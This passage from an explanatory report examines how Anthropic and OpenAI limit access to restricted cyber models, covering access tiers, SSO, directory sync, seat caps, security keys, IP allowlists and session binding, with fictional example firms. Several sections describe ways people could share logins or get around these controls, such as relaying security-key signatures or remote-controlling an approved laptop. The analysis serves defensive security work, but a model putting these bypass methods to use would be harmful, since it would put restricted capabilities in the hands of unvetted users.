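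Anthropic's rules are no clearer about Joel. The help page doesn't state that the people an administrator adds to Defense Access must be employees. But it describes the tier as being for security teams and "other employees" who regularly do security work, so non-employees may not qualify. For Red Team Access, Joel would have to belong to the team named in the application, and the rule about outside testers would be another reason to keep him out.

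Joel could apply for Defense Access as an individual, but this might not help. Individual access covers only him, and work for a client such as Tarnbrook counts as external use. Anthropic wants a company officer to sign off on external services, and it isn't obvious how a self-employed analyst would meet that requirement.

An outsourced security team is easier to classify. Suppose Tarnbrook hires Halden, a fictional security company, to watch its network at night. Halden's analysts work for Halden, so they probably don't count as Tarnbrook's own personnel. Under OpenAI's August addendum, Tarnbrook can't give them its credentials without written consent. The Daybreak partner program is the intended route. OpenAI describes managed services in which the partner's trained staff operate the model and "customers receive the outcome".

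With Anthropic, Halden would need its own tier and then approval as a managed service. The rule about testing firms doesn't quite fit a company that monitors networks, but the definition of external use does. As a result, Halden couldn't show Ruth the raw output from its own sessions, even if she is an approved user of the same model in Tarnbrook's workspace. She would have to ask the model herself.

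Pellow, the card-terminal subsidiary, must submit its own application to get access on its own Anthropic account. The same is true at OpenAI if Pellow buys the service separately, because OpenAI then gives it a separate organization ID.

The contracts are less clear on whether Pavel can invite Pellow's engineers into Tarnbrook's account. OpenAI's general contract lets a customer's affiliates, meaning companies under common control, use its account, and makes the customer liable for what they do. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company terms, found the liability clause still in force in a version captured on August 19, 2026. But the cyber addendum names a single entity as the customer and limits use to that entity's own personnel. The addendum is the more specific document, so the cautious reading is that Pellow's engineers need OpenAI's agreement first.

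Nothing in Anthropic's published controls stops an administrator from adding users from a subsidiary. But Anthropic defines internal use as work on "your own organization's code, products, and infrastructure", and doesn't explain whether a parent company may count its subsidiary's products as its own. Elsewhere on the same page, "organization" sometimes means a company and sometimes a single account. If it means an account in this definition, Ruth's team might need approval for external use just to scan Pellow's terminals.

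Suppose Tarnbrook buys Fennick, a fictional startup that detects card fraud. If Fennick has no approved access, it is in the same position as Pellow. If OpenAI had already approved Fennick, the answer depends partly on how the sale works. If Tarnbrook buys the shares and keeps Fennick as a separate company, the customer in the contract stays the same. If Tarnbrook absorbs substantially all of Fennick's business, Fennick can transfer the general contract with 30 days' written notice.

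Neither kind of sale clearly preserves Fennick's cyber approval. A new owner could well count as a material change to the application, which Fennick would have to report, and OpenAI could ask for more documents before letting it continue. Anthropic's help page has no specific rule on acquisitions, but Anthropic's ownership rule could end Fennick's access immediately if a company headquartered in China bought more than half the shares, even if Fennick's staff, office and logins stayed the same.

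In the last case, the client sees only a finished report. A chain of shops pays Tarnbrook to test its checkout system. Ruth uses the restricted model, checks the findings and sends the shops a written list of problems. The shops' staff are not unvetted users, because they never prompt the model. Tarnbrook still needs approval from Anthropic for a managed service. At OpenAI, the work falls outside Daybreak's internal use, so Tarnbrook would need to use the partner program.

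If Ruth pastes the model's answers into the report without reviewing them, the job no longer meets Anthropic's definition of a managed service. Anthropic doesn't specify how much she has to change, or whether she may include a working exploit that the model wrote and she has tested. An exploit would help the shops' developers, but it would help anyone they forwarded the report to just as much.

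## Tying each login to a named person

OpenAI's contract bans shared logins, and Anthropic limits how many people may use its two upper tiers. Both rules are hard to enforce unless each login belongs to one identifiable person. Both developers therefore let a company give every user a separate account and link the accounts to its staff directory. This produces a decent record of who should have access, but its accuracy depends on the employer at nearly every step.

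### Inviting a user

Suppose Tarnbrook hires Ines, a malware analyst. Pavel enters her work e-mail address in Claude Console and chooses her role. Anthropic then e-mails her an invitation, which expires after 21 days, according to Anthropic's *Admin API*. Once she accepts, she has an account in her own name, and Pavel can add her to the workspace that has the restricted model.

Tarnbrook can also automate this, in either of two ways described in Anthropic's *Set up JIT or SCIM provisioning*. With just-in-time provisioning, Tarnbrook's IT staff assign Ines to the Claude application in the company's sign-in system, and Anthropic creates her account when she first logs in. With directory sync, the sign-in system sends Anthropic a list of users and any later changes, so her account exists before she logs in. (The standard for sending the list is called SCIM.)

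Automation saves Pavel work, but it means a routine IT decision can give someone access to a restricted model. The risk is greatest on Anthropic's Team plan, where a company can't limit Defense Access to some of its users. If Tarnbrook used that plan with just-in-time accounts, an IT worker might assign the sales staff to the Claude application so they could draft e-mails, which would also give them the models with fewer refusals.

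### One login, step by step

With single sign-on, or SSO, Ines logs in to the AI service through her employer's identity system. The AI service relies on a statement from that system instead of checking her password or security key itself. NIST, the US standards agency, calls the general method federation.

To set this up, Tarnbrook proves that it owns its e-mail domain by adding a code from Anthropic to the domain's public records, as Anthropic's *Set up single sign-on (SSO)* explains. Tarnbrook's identity system holds a secret key for signing statements. Anthropic gets the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one. After that, a login goes like this:

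1. Ines chooses "Continue with SSO" in Claude Console, which sends her browser to Tarnbrook's identity system.
2. The identity system checks her password and second factor, or finds that she logged in recently and lets her through.
3. It creates a short statement about the login, called an assertion, and signs it.
4. Her browser passes the statement to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's server checks the statement, finds her account and issues a session token.

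NIST's *General-Purpose IdPs* lists what the statement must contain. (IdP stands for identity provider, NIST's term for the identity system.) The statement must name the system that issued it and the service it is meant for. It must also give the time of issue, the period during which the service may accept it, the time when the system last checked the user, and a unique number that lets the service reject a reused copy. A signature covers the whole statement. The statement normally identifies the user's account, but it must not contain her password.

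NIST writes these guidelines for federal agencies, and private companies can choose whether to follow them. The common sign-on standards are also largely voluntary.

### What the employer vouches for

A valid statement proves that Tarnbrook's identity system signed it for Ines's account at a certain time. This is useful because Tarnbrook can tell much better than Anthropic who works there. But if a manager asked IT for an account called "Night Analyst" and gave the password to four people, the system would sign the same kind of statement for that account. A dishonest administrator could also create accounts for employees who don't exist.

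The statement doesn't show that anyone screened Ines, either. Under NIST's rules, the statement or the agreement behind it must indicate how thoroughly someone confirmed the user's identity, but "no claim" is acceptable. Confirming her name is also a much smaller task than checking her background.

It also doesn't show who is at the keyboard. NIST gives the example of a user who opens a new service half an hour after logging in to the identity system. The identity system can confirm her identity without requiring her password again, but it must report how long ago it last checked, and the service can require a new check. If Ines lent Joel her unlocked laptop during that half hour, he could open Claude Console, and Anthropic would receive a genuine statement identifying the user as Ines.

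Once Anthropic accepts the statement, it manages a session separate from the employer's. NIST notes that this session usually lasts far longer than the statement, and that logging out of the employer's system doesn't necessarily end it. If she logs in herself in the morning, Joel could therefore use her account all afternoon.

### Making single sign-on compulsory

SSO adds little if people can log in without it. When a company sets up SSO with Anthropic but doesn't require it, users can still log in by e-mail. OpenAI lets administrators set SSO to "Required", "Optional" or "Off" for each product. A company's rules on second factors and devices apply only to people who sign in through its identity system. OpenAI warns that some users may bypass those rules under the "Optional" setting.

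As of early December 2026, OpenAI tells customers to enforce SSO in every organization or workspace where they use Daybreak Red, but it doesn't demand this for Blue. Anthropic requires SSO only for Specialized Access, where applicants declare that they have it in place. For Red Team Access, Anthropic asks for accounts on the company's own e-mail domain, which is a weaker link to the staff directory than SSO.

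Even under the "Required" setting, the owner of a ChatGPT workspace can exempt a member whose e-mail address is outside the company's verified domains. If Joel joined with his own business address, he would normally have to use SSO, but an owner could let him log in without it. OpenAI also exempted some outsiders who were already members when it introduced this setting, so that they wouldn't lose access. The Daybreak onboarding guide doesn't mention these exemptions. An owner who wants every Daybreak Red user to go through the company's identity system would have to check each member for an exemption.

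### Roles and groups

Permission to use Daybreak is separate from the ability to log in. Ines can log in to Tarnbrook's ChatGPT workspace and still get standard refusals, because nobody has given her a role with Daybreak access. To limit access to the security team, the workspace owner switches Daybreak off in the default settings and then on for the team's role. A user can hold a role directly or through a group, so the owner has to check both.

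On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, a company can attach the restricted models to a custom role, attach the role to a group, and set the group's membership from its staff directory. When an employee moves to marketing and IT changes her group in the directory, she loses access to the models even if nobody remembers she had it. But this setup can also give people access by accident, for example if someone adds the whole IT department to the "security" group so that it can read the security team's incident reports.

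Access groups on other platforms may need to be updated separately. In August 2026, before Anthropic introduced its current tiers, Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* told customers of its programming tool to create a dedicated group for people who needed Anthropic's cyber access. Cursor keeps these groups separate from the ones it syncs from a staff directory, so when someone changes department in the directory, the dedicated group might not be updated.

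### Removing a leaver

People often keep working logins after they leave a job. CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey Suggests 4 in 10 Workers Use Former Work Passwords* (2025) reports that three in five of those who had used an old employer's accounts got in because nobody had changed the password. Another 28% got in through coworkers who still worked there. Compulsory SSO deals fairly well with unchanged passwords, because the employer has no separate password for the AI service to change when someone leaves. It does much less to stop current employees from giving former coworkers access.

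When Ines leaves Tarnbrook, Pavel has to remove her himself if he invited her by hand. If Tarnbrook uses just-in-time provisioning, IT can block her logins by unassigning her from the Claude application, but she stays on the member list until an administrator removes her. If she is still in an approved workspace, she presumably still takes up one of its seats. Removing her only in Claude isn't enough, because Anthropic would recreate her account the next time she logged in through SSO.

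Directory sync removes her automatically, though not always at once. Microsoft's Entra, a widely used identity system, sends changes to Anthropic every 40 minutes. Most identity systems take 30 to 40 minutes to sync with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *SCIM Integration FAQ*, while Okta syncs immediately. The delay could matter a lot when a company dismisses someone without notice.

A bigger weakness is that OpenAI's sync covers only the users it manages. If Pavel added Joel by hand because Joel wasn't in the staff directory, deletions from the directory won't remove him. Suspending someone in the identity system may not be enough either, because some systems leave the person assigned to the ChatGPT application, and the sync can then add them back.

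Organizations also need a way to end sessions that are already open. Anthropic's *User management* describes a "sign out everywhere" command for Enterprise customers that ends a member's sessions on every browser and device, and cuts off apps such as Claude Code within an hour. But the person can sign in again immediately unless someone has also closed the account. The command doesn't stop API keys, or coding sessions and scheduled jobs that run on Anthropic's servers. Removing a person from a Claude Console organization stops their personal keys, but keys that belong to a workspace keep working, including any copies the person kept.

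Pavel may be the hardest person to remove if he leaves. Each Claude organization has one Primary Owner. Directory sync skips that person, and nobody else in the organization can sign them out. If Pavel holds that role, Tarnbrook can block his new logins by requiring SSO and disabling his account in its own system, but he will keep his membership and role.

### Seat limits

Anthropic caps the number of approved users in its most permissive tiers. As of early December 2026, an organization can have up to 75 in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access, while Defense Access has no default limit. Only members of the team named in the application may fill the capped seats. Anthropic doesn't ask in-house teams for a roster, so it probably relies on the administrator's honesty to enforce this rule.

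Every organization administrator also counts as a seat, even one who never sends a prompt. A bank with 70 testers and eight administrators who aren't testers would need 78 seats for Red Team Access. Anthropic doesn't give a reason, but its *Claude Console roles and permissions* states that organization administrators automatically have administrator rights in every workspace, which may be the reason.

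If an organization goes over its limit, every workspace loses access to the program until the number falls back within it. The bank would have to remove three people, or take administrator rights from three, before any of its testers could work again. This gives companies a good reason to keep few administrators and promptly remove people who leave, but it also means one careless promotion to administrator could stop the whole team's testing.

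OpenAI's onboarding guide sets no maximum number of users for either Daybreak tier.

### Why the number of users matters

The more people have access, the more likely it is that at least one will share it. Suppose each user has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, and that one user's behavior doesn't affect another's. The chance that a particular user doesn't share is 0.99. The chance that none of 25 users shares is 0.99 multiplied by itself 25 times, or about 0.78, which leaves a 22% chance that somebody does. In general, for *n* users who each share with probability *p*, the chance of at least one case is

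1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The 1% is an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for restricted models. The table shows how much the answer changes with the rate.

| Chance that one user shares in a year | 25 users | 75 users | 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 7.2% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 52.9% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 72.3% | 97.9% | over 99.9% |

The assumption that users act independently is also doubtful. People on the same night shift copy each other's habits, and a manager who tells one analyst to lend a login has probably told others. Sharing is therefore likely to be concentrated in a few teams, which makes the chance that a given company has any sharing lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case where either all 75 users share or none do, that chance is 1%. The average number of people who share each year is still 0.25 for 25 users, 0.75 for 75 and 10 for 1,000.

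A cap limits the risk from each organization, but the developer faces the combined risk from all of them. Project Glasswing had about 200 members in June. If each filled 25 seats, there would be 5,000 users, and at the same illustrative rate about 50 of them would share access every year.

### Whether scarce seats encourage sharing

A cap may also make each user more likely to share a login. If a company has filled its 75 seats and another tester needs the model for one afternoon, the company can't buy her a seat as it could with ordinary software, but she can borrow a colleague's login in a minute.

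The best available comparison is with software that companies license per user. JumpCloud's *Shared SaaS Accounts and How to Pinpoint Them* lists the cost of extra seats as one reason teams share accounts, but gives no data for this, and JumpCloud sells tools for managing logins. In an older survey of 1,507 American adults, SurveyMonkey's *Why people share passwords with coworkers* found that 34% shared passwords or accounts at work. More than 40% of those who shared did so to collaborate more easily, according to TechRadar's *The dangers of password sharing at work*, which is written from SurveyMonkey's point of view. The article infers that these people either lacked seats or had tools with poor features for teamwork. Which of these was true can't be determined from the answers, and SurveyMonkey has an interest in the conclusion because it sells team accounts.

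Money seems to be a motive in the related case of people using a former employer's accounts. CPA Practice Advisor reports that 53% of them did so to avoid paying for a tool or service.

Some evidence about people without their own access comes from hospitals. *The role of undergraduate medical students training in respect for patient confidentiality* reports that 145 of the students surveyed, or 59.2%, had opened patients' electronic records with a login supplied by a health professional. But people also lend logins for other reasons. Staff interviewed for *Persisting workarounds in Electronic Health Record System use* mostly denied doing it, and said that those who did were short of time or had no computer nearby, problems that extra accounts wouldn't solve.

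These sources make it plausible that scarcity encourages sharing, but none compares sharing before and after a company limited its seats, so they can't show how large the effect is. It would have to be large to cancel out the benefit of a cap. At the 1% rate, ten of 1,000 users would share their logins in an average year. If only 75 people had seats, about 13% of them would have to share to reach the same number. This comparison counts only lenders, though, and someone whose seat is in demand could lend it to several colleagues.

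Anthropic's rules also allow some ways to deal with a shortage of seats. A tester without a Red Team seat can still use Defense Access, which covers a good deal of security work. Pavel can also reassign a seat from someone who no longer needs it to another member of the named team. If he does this within the hour, most people will have little reason to borrow a password, but if he takes two weeks, some probably will.

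### Which second factors two people can share

Multi-factor authentication requires either a second proof of identity besides a password or a single device that combines two proofs, such as a security key with a PIN. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current standard for logins, states that its security levels protect against theft but "are not intended to protect against willful disclosure". It adds that very few technical controls can detect or prevent deliberate sharing.

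NIST's *Syncable Authenticators* also says outright that a determined user can share any kind of authenticator. But some kinds take more effort to share than others. The table shows what Ines would have to do to let Joel into her account. A passkey is a secret key, stored on a phone, computer or security key, that replaces the password. Some passkeys sync between devices through a cloud service, and others can't leave the device.

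| Method | How Ines could share it | Whether Joel needs her help next time |
|---|---|---|
| Password alone | She tells him the password | No |
| One-time code from a text message | She reads him the code | Yes |
| One-time code from an app | She reads him the code, or copies the app's setup secret to his phone | Only if she reads out codes |
| Approval request on her phone | She taps "approve" when he logs in | Yes |
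| Synced passkey | She sends it to him, if the cloud service allows sharing | No |
| Passkey that can't leave the device | She hands him the device and its PIN | Only if he gives it back |

Login methods that need Ines's help every time make sharing a nuisance, especially if Joel works at night. But he needs her help once per login, not once per prompt, so if the AI service keeps him signed in for a week, she has to read out only one code a week.

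Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses credentials that a fake login page can't capture and reuse. Anthropic already requires it for its two upper tiers and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on December 15, 2026. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that, under a rule that took effect on June 1, an organization can declare that its SSO includes phishing-resistant sign-in instead of enrolling each user in OpenAI's own protection scheme.

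Phishing resistance protects Ines from being tricked, but it doesn't stop her from sharing her login on purpose. A synced passkey can be phishing-resistant because it works only on the genuine website, but some cloud services let its owner send it to a friend. Some of these services require the two people's devices to be close together, while others are less strict. NIST advises employers to use device management software to keep passkeys on approved devices. Tarnbrook can do this on a laptop it owns, but it is much harder on a contractor's own phone.

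## Tying access to a particular device or network

Ruth can message Joel her password and still have it herself, but she can't send him a copy of a secret that never leaves a piece of hardware. If the login needs that secret, she has to hand over the hardware or help him log in. OpenAI requires this kind of device binding from individual members of its cyber program. For people who get access through an organization, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rely on what the organization tells them about its sign-in and devices.

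### How a security key works

A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or connects wirelessly to a phone. It stores secret keys and uses them to sign messages. *Web Authentication* (2026), published by the web standards organization W3C, sets out how websites should use these devices.

When Ruth registers a security key with a service, the device generates two mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key stays inside the device, and the service stores the public key with Ruth's account. As with single sign-on (SSO), the public key can check signatures but not create them, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from it.

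A later login goes like this:

1. The service sends Ruth's browser a challenge, which is a fresh random number. In W3C's sample code it is 32 bytes long, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different values.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the security key, along with the identity of the website that sent it.
3. Ruth touches the key and, if the service wants it, enters a PIN or scans her finger.
4. The key signs a block of data that covers both the challenge and the website's identity.
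5. The service looks up Ruth's public key and uses it to check the signature.

The security key uses the private key *d* to sign the data *m*, producing *s* = Sign(*d*, *m*). The service accepts the login if Verify(*Q*, *m*, *s*) is true, where *Q* is the public key.

If Ruth sent Joel the signature, he couldn't use it for his next login, because the service would send a different challenge. A password is the same every time, so she could share it in one message. The signature also covers the website's identity, so a fake login page can't collect one that works on the real site. An attacker who broke into the service would find only public keys, which can't be used to log in.

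### Which passkeys can leave the device

A passkey is a private key of this kind. A cloud service copies a synced passkey to the user's other devices, but passkeys on most physical security keys can't be exported. W3C gives the workplace example of an employer that mails each worker a security key with a passkey already on it and sends a temporary PIN by another route.

NIST requires a non-exportable key at the highest of its three levels of login security. At the middle level, a service only has to offer a phishing-resistant option.

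An ordinary login signature doesn't prove what kind of device made it. A service that wants to exclude synced passkeys can use key attestation, a signed statement from a security key about its make and model. The manufacturer puts a separate signing key in the device at the factory. When Ruth registers the device, it uses that key to sign a statement covering its model and her new public key. The service checks the statement against the manufacturer's certificate and can refuse models it doesn't trust. If that model never lets the private key leave the device, one check at registration covers every later login with that key. But attestation doesn't show who is using the device, so Joel could be using Ruth's or his own of the same model.

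### OpenAI's rule for individual members

Suppose Joel applies to Daybreak Blue as an individual, for his own research. As of early December 2026, OpenAI requires him to have a paid plan, turn on its Advanced Account Security setting and register at least one physical security key. The exact model of key must have current certification for FIDO2, the industry standard for such keys, and it must be impossible to export the private keys stored on it. A passkey on his phone, on his computer or in a password manager doesn't count.

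OpenAI checks the security key's attestation when Joel adds it. His browser may ask to share information about the key's model, and he has to agree. OpenAI currently refuses two models by name, the TrustKey T110 and T120.

OpenAI tightened the rule in stages. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on April 30, required individual members who used the company's most permissive cyber models to turn on Advanced Account Security from June 1. That setting accepts software passkeys, but on July 12 Mitchell (2026) reported in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for cyber access* that members would also need a hardware-backed passkey by September 1 or go back to default model access. OpenAI's help page now gives the deadline for existing members as October 1.

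If Joel turns the setting off or removes his only qualifying key, he can lose his approval. Fixing the setup doesn't restore it automatically. He has to verify his identity again and reapply, and OpenAI may turn him down. This gives him a good reason to keep the key registered. But lending the key to a friend changes nothing in his settings, so it wouldn't trigger the penalty.

OpenAI's published rule also requires Joel only to register a physical key, not to use it for every login. Advanced Account Security requires two sign-in methods, and only one has to be a physical key. The other can be a passkey that syncs through the cloud, so someone who got hold of that passkey might be able to log in without the physical key.

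Account recovery is harder to abuse. Under the setting, OpenAI disables recovery by e-mail and text message, and its support staff can't reset a login, however convincing the request. Joel instead saves a set of single-use recovery keys. He could copy these codes and send them to anyone, but OpenAI makes the user wait 48 hours after entering one, so they are a poor way to share an account briefly.

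### What organizations declare instead

Ruth can't use this setting if Tarnbrook manages her account, because OpenAI doesn't offer it for enterprise-managed accounts. Tarnbrook can instead declare that its SSO is phishing-resistant. Ruth then registers her security key with Tarnbrook, and OpenAI never sees the key's attestation. Joel works alone, so OpenAI checks his hardware key itself, but it relies on Tarnbrook to check staff keys.

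A member of a ChatGPT Business workspace can have Daybreak Blue as an individual rather than through the organization, in which case OpenAI still requires the physical key.

The table compares the published requirements as of early December 2026. GPT-6 Cyber is a specialized OpenAI model that requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red.

| Access route | Sign-in | Device or network |
|---|---|---|
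| OpenAI, individual Daybreak member | At least one certified physical key on the account | None listed |
| OpenAI, organization with Daybreak Red | SSO, with enforcement switched on | IP allowlist by default for GPT-6 Cyber through the API |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Multi-factor; phishing-resistant from December 15 | None listed |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant | Organization-controlled devices and outbound network controls |
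| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Phishing-resistant, plus SSO | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |

Anthropic asks organizations to attest that they meet these requirements. This is self-attestation, meaning the organization itself declares that it complies. It is very different from a security key's attestation, which is a statement signed by the key.

Anthropic doesn't define "organization-controlled devices" on its help page. The plain meaning is that Tarnbrook, not the tester, decides what runs on the machine. Everyone an administrator adds must meet the tier's requirements. So if Joel joined a Red Team Access workspace, he probably couldn't use his own laptop, but Tarnbrook could lend him one.

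A managed device is one that an employer controls through software that can install updates, block unapproved programs and erase the machine remotely. The software can also block remote-control programs, which would otherwise let Joel use Ruth's laptop from home. How much this helps depends on the settings Tarnbrook chooses.

Outbound network controls usually limit which outside addresses a company's computers can contact. They could stop malware from sending a stolen session token to an attacker, or keep a security test from reaching a system that nobody agreed to test. They wouldn't stop an approved user from letting an unapproved colleague use her computer.

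### Allowing only certain networks

An IP allowlist is a list of network addresses from which a service will accept requests. OpenAI requires one by default for access to GPT-6 Cyber through its API, which companies use to connect their own software to the model.

Suppose Tarnbrook's office reaches the internet through the address 203.0.113.10. An owner of Tarnbrook's account adds that address to the account's IP allowlist and turns the list on. If someone then steals an API key and uses it from home, OpenAI rejects the request even though the key is valid. According to OpenAI's *IP allowlist*, a list can have up to 50 entries, each a single address or a range. A range such as 203.0.113.0/24 covers 256 addresses. A project can have its own list, which replaces the organization's list instead of adding to it. An administrator who gives one project a looser list would therefore weaken that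 project's protection without changing the company-wide setting.

Restricting access to listed networks works well against a leaked key, as long as the thief is outside those networks. But the service receives only the last address a request came from. If Joel connects to Tarnbrook's private network from home, and that network forwards his traffic through the office, OpenAI sees the office address. Questions that shopkeepers type into Tarnbrook's fraud tool also get through, since they reach OpenAI from Tarnbrook's server, which is presumably on the list.

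OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* similarly warns companies that an allowlist of OpenAI's addresses shows that a request came from a network OpenAI operates, "not a specific user or workspace". An allowlist of Tarnbrook's addresses likewise shows that a request came through Tarnbrook's network, but not who sent it.

The API allowlist doesn't cover people who sign in through a browser. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes a separate, optional list for them in Enterprise and Edu workspaces. If a company sets up only the API list, its staff could still log in to ChatGPT from anywhere.

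### After the login

A security key protects the login, but not the session token that the service issues afterwards. In a browser, the token is usually a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. A thief who copies Ruth's cookie needs neither her password nor her security key. According to *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026), software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system.

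Google designed Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) with Microsoft's help to make stolen cookies expire quickly. After a user logs in, the browser creates a key pair in the laptop's security chip. The service records the public key and issues a short-lived cookie. When the cookie expires, the service sends a challenge, the chip signs it, and the service issues a new cookie, all without any action from the user.

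*Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025) gives five to ten minutes as a typical lifetime for the cookie. A thief can use a stolen cookie until it expires but can't renew it. The same limits make deliberate sharing tedious. If each cookie lasts five minutes, Ruth would have to send Joel 96 of them to cover an eight-hour shift, though she could write a script to do it.

Ackerman and colleagues report that session theft fell significantly among the sessions Google protected this way. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

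Support for DBSC is still limited. On May 28, 2026, Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* announced that protection was on by default for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. Delitz, who checked browser support in early October, lists DBSC as available in Chrome on Windows, rolling out in Chrome on Macs, and released in version 147 of Microsoft's Edge. No Safari release with DBSC has been announced, Firefox's developer Mozilla has taken a negative position, and no browser offers it on phones. Each website also has to add DBSC to its own servers. Helme's *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS* reports that Report URI, a web security service, had turned it on for 10% of its users.

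Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) among its published requirements for restricted models. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security instead shortens sessions, e-mails users about new logins and shows them which sessions are open. Shorter sessions limit how long a thief can use a stolen token. The alerts help an account holder notice a theft, but they don't help OpenAI detect an account that its holder has lent out.

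Browsers that don't support DBSC get an ordinary cookie by default, so Ruth could log in with Firefox and send Joel a cookie that he could use for the whole session. A service could refuse sessions without DBSC, but that would also lock out honest Firefox and Safari users. The fallback can also happen by accident. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes two problems that turned protected sessions back into ordinary ones while everything seemed to be working.

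The draft standard, W3C's *Device Bound Session Credentials* (DBSC, 2025), doesn't guarantee which device a session belongs to, a limit that matters more for sharing. If Ruth visits Joel, plugs her security key into his laptop and logs in, his browser will create the session's key pair in his laptop's chip. Joel can then keep using her account until the session ends, even after she takes her security key home. DBSC would still be working as designed, protecting Joel's session from thieves.

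Single sign-on (SSO) adds another complication, because one login can open several services. W3C points out that malware on a user's laptop could use that login to start a new session with a key the malware controls. The proposed fix is for the AI service to accept only the device key that the employer's system already uses. Ackerman and colleagues list this fix as work in progress.

### Tokens that a program can't simply pass on

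Programs that call a model directly don't normally use browser cookies. Two internet standards offer similar protection for their tokens.

RFC 8705 ties an access token to a certificate, which is a signed file that links a public key to a name, such as a server's. When a program requests a token, the issuer records a fingerprint of the program's certificate in the token. Each time the program uses the token, the service checks that the connection uses the same certificate and that the program holds the matching private key.

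Under RFC 9449, known as DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the program creates its own key pair and the issuer ties the token to the public key, so the program doesn't need a certificate. With every request, the program signs a short statement that includes the web address, the type of request and the time. The service checks the signature and can reject a statement it has seen before.

Under either standard, someone who copies only the token can't use it. But neither standard requires the private key to be kept in special hardware. If a program keeps the key in an ordinary file, Ruth can send Joel that file along with the token.

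OpenAI offers something close to RFC 8705. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* describes an optional setting that requires programs to present an accepted certificate as well as their usual API key or token. However, OpenAI doesn't tie the token to one certificate. *Mutual TLS* states that even the short-lived tokens programs can get by presenting a certificate use neither DPoP nor certificate binding.

Suppose Tarnbrook has a scanning server and a test server, each with its own accepted certificate. An outsider who stole the scanning server's token couldn't use it without an accepted certificate. But someone who copied the token to the test server could use it there, because OpenAI checks the token and the certificate separately. A certificate-bound token wouldn't work on the test server, because it would be tied to the scanning server's certificate.

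OpenAI also doesn't check whether a certificate's issuer has revoked it. If a server's private key leaked, Tarnbrook would have to change its certificate settings at OpenAI, not just have the issuer revoke the certificate.

### The developer who mailed his login token to China

In January 2013, an investigator at the telecommunications company Verizon published an account of an employee who gave away the hardware he needed to log in. The employee worked for an unnamed US critical infrastructure company that let its developers work from home on certain days. To connect, developers needed a password and a code from a key fob, a pocket device that displays a new code at regular intervals.

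In May 2012, the company started reading its remote-access logs every day, according to Valentine's *Case Study* (2013). It found a live connection from Shenyang, China, under the name of a developer who was sitting at his desk in the office. The security team suspected unknown malware and called in Verizon, whose investigators found that the connections went back at least six months. SecurityWeek's *Security Audit Discovered Coder Who Outsourced His Job to China* reports that they found invoices from a Shenyang firm on the developer's computer and learned that he had sent the firm his fob by FedEx.

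A developer paid a firm to do his job while he spent his days on Reddit and eBay. His performance reviews called him the best developer in the building. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Outsourced* (2013) puts the firm's fee at less than a fifth of his salary, while The Register's *Outsourcing your own job much more common than first thought* (2013) puts it at a third.

Almost everything public about the case comes from Verizon, which didn't name the company or the man. The Register reported that several other companies phoned Verizon to ask whether the story was about them. This suggests he wasn't the only one, but it doesn't show how common such arrangements were.

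The fob worked as designed throughout, since it showed that whoever logged in had the fob. A modern security key wouldn't have changed much, because he could have mailed that too, along with its PIN. Sharing hardware does have a drawback for the owner, who can't use it while someone else has it, but this man worked at the office and apparently managed without the fob while it was in China.

An allowlist would have blocked the direct connection from Shenyang. The developer could have got around it by leaving a computer running in the office for the subcontractor to control remotely. The subcontractor's work would then have reached the employer's systems from an approved device on an approved network.

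The same method would work for Ruth. She could let Joel control her laptop over the internet, or run a small program on it that passes his prompts to the model and sends back the answers. The DBSC draft doesn't try to prevent this, and warns that any program running under the user's name can probably still get the security chip to sign. If Joel has to log in from his own computer, software can pass the challenge to the security key plugged into Ruth's computer and return the signature. All of these take more work than sending a password, and most require Ruth to stay involved, which should discourage casual favors more than paid arrangements.

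### Bloomberg's fingerprint login

Bloomberg, whose news service reported the Mythos Preview leak, has long tried to tie access to a person as well as a device. Its main product is the Bloomberg Terminal, an expensive subscription service for financial data and trading. In 2003, it began letting clients use the service from more than one place if they installed fingerprint readers, according to WatersTechnology's *2003 Bloomberg Courts More Controversy*.

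Bloomberg built a finger scanner into its keyboard and made a portable one, the B-Unit, about the size of a credit card. To set up a B-Unit, a customer logs in with a password and types the unit's serial number. She holds its light sensor up to a flashing box on the computer screen to link the unit to her account. She then scans one finger several times and types the four-digit code the unit displays. From then on, she uses that finger to log in.

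If Ruth had such an account, she could lend Joel the password and the B-Unit, but she would still have to be there to scan her finger at the start of each session. This is an improvement on a key with a PIN, since she could give him both the key and the PIN. But a finger scan at login doesn't show who uses the terminal ten minutes later.

Bloomberg also had a commercial reason to prevent sharing. Bloomberg Anywhere, which people can use from any location, can be associated with only one user, as NYU Libraries' *Can I get access to Bloomberg Anywhere (i.e. remote access to Bloomberg)?* explains. The university doesn't subscribe to it, so students have to use a terminal on site. Companies also share office terminals, and during the pandemic many finance teams shared theirs remotely through a backup service, until Bloomberg ended the arrangement in 2022. Some then considered paying for Bloomberg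 Anywhere, according to NeuGroup's *The Sun Sets for Some on Easy, Shared Access to Bloomberg Terminals*. Bloomberg could impose strict controls because its customers needed the product enough to accept them. Companies that want a restricted model may accept strict controls for the same reason.

Collecting fingerprints creates legal problems that a security key doesn't. Sources quoted in WatersTechnology's *Bloomberg Questioned in France* said that Bloomberg's fingerprint scanners conflicted with guidelines from the French data-protection regulator, and that the company could no longer introduce them in France.

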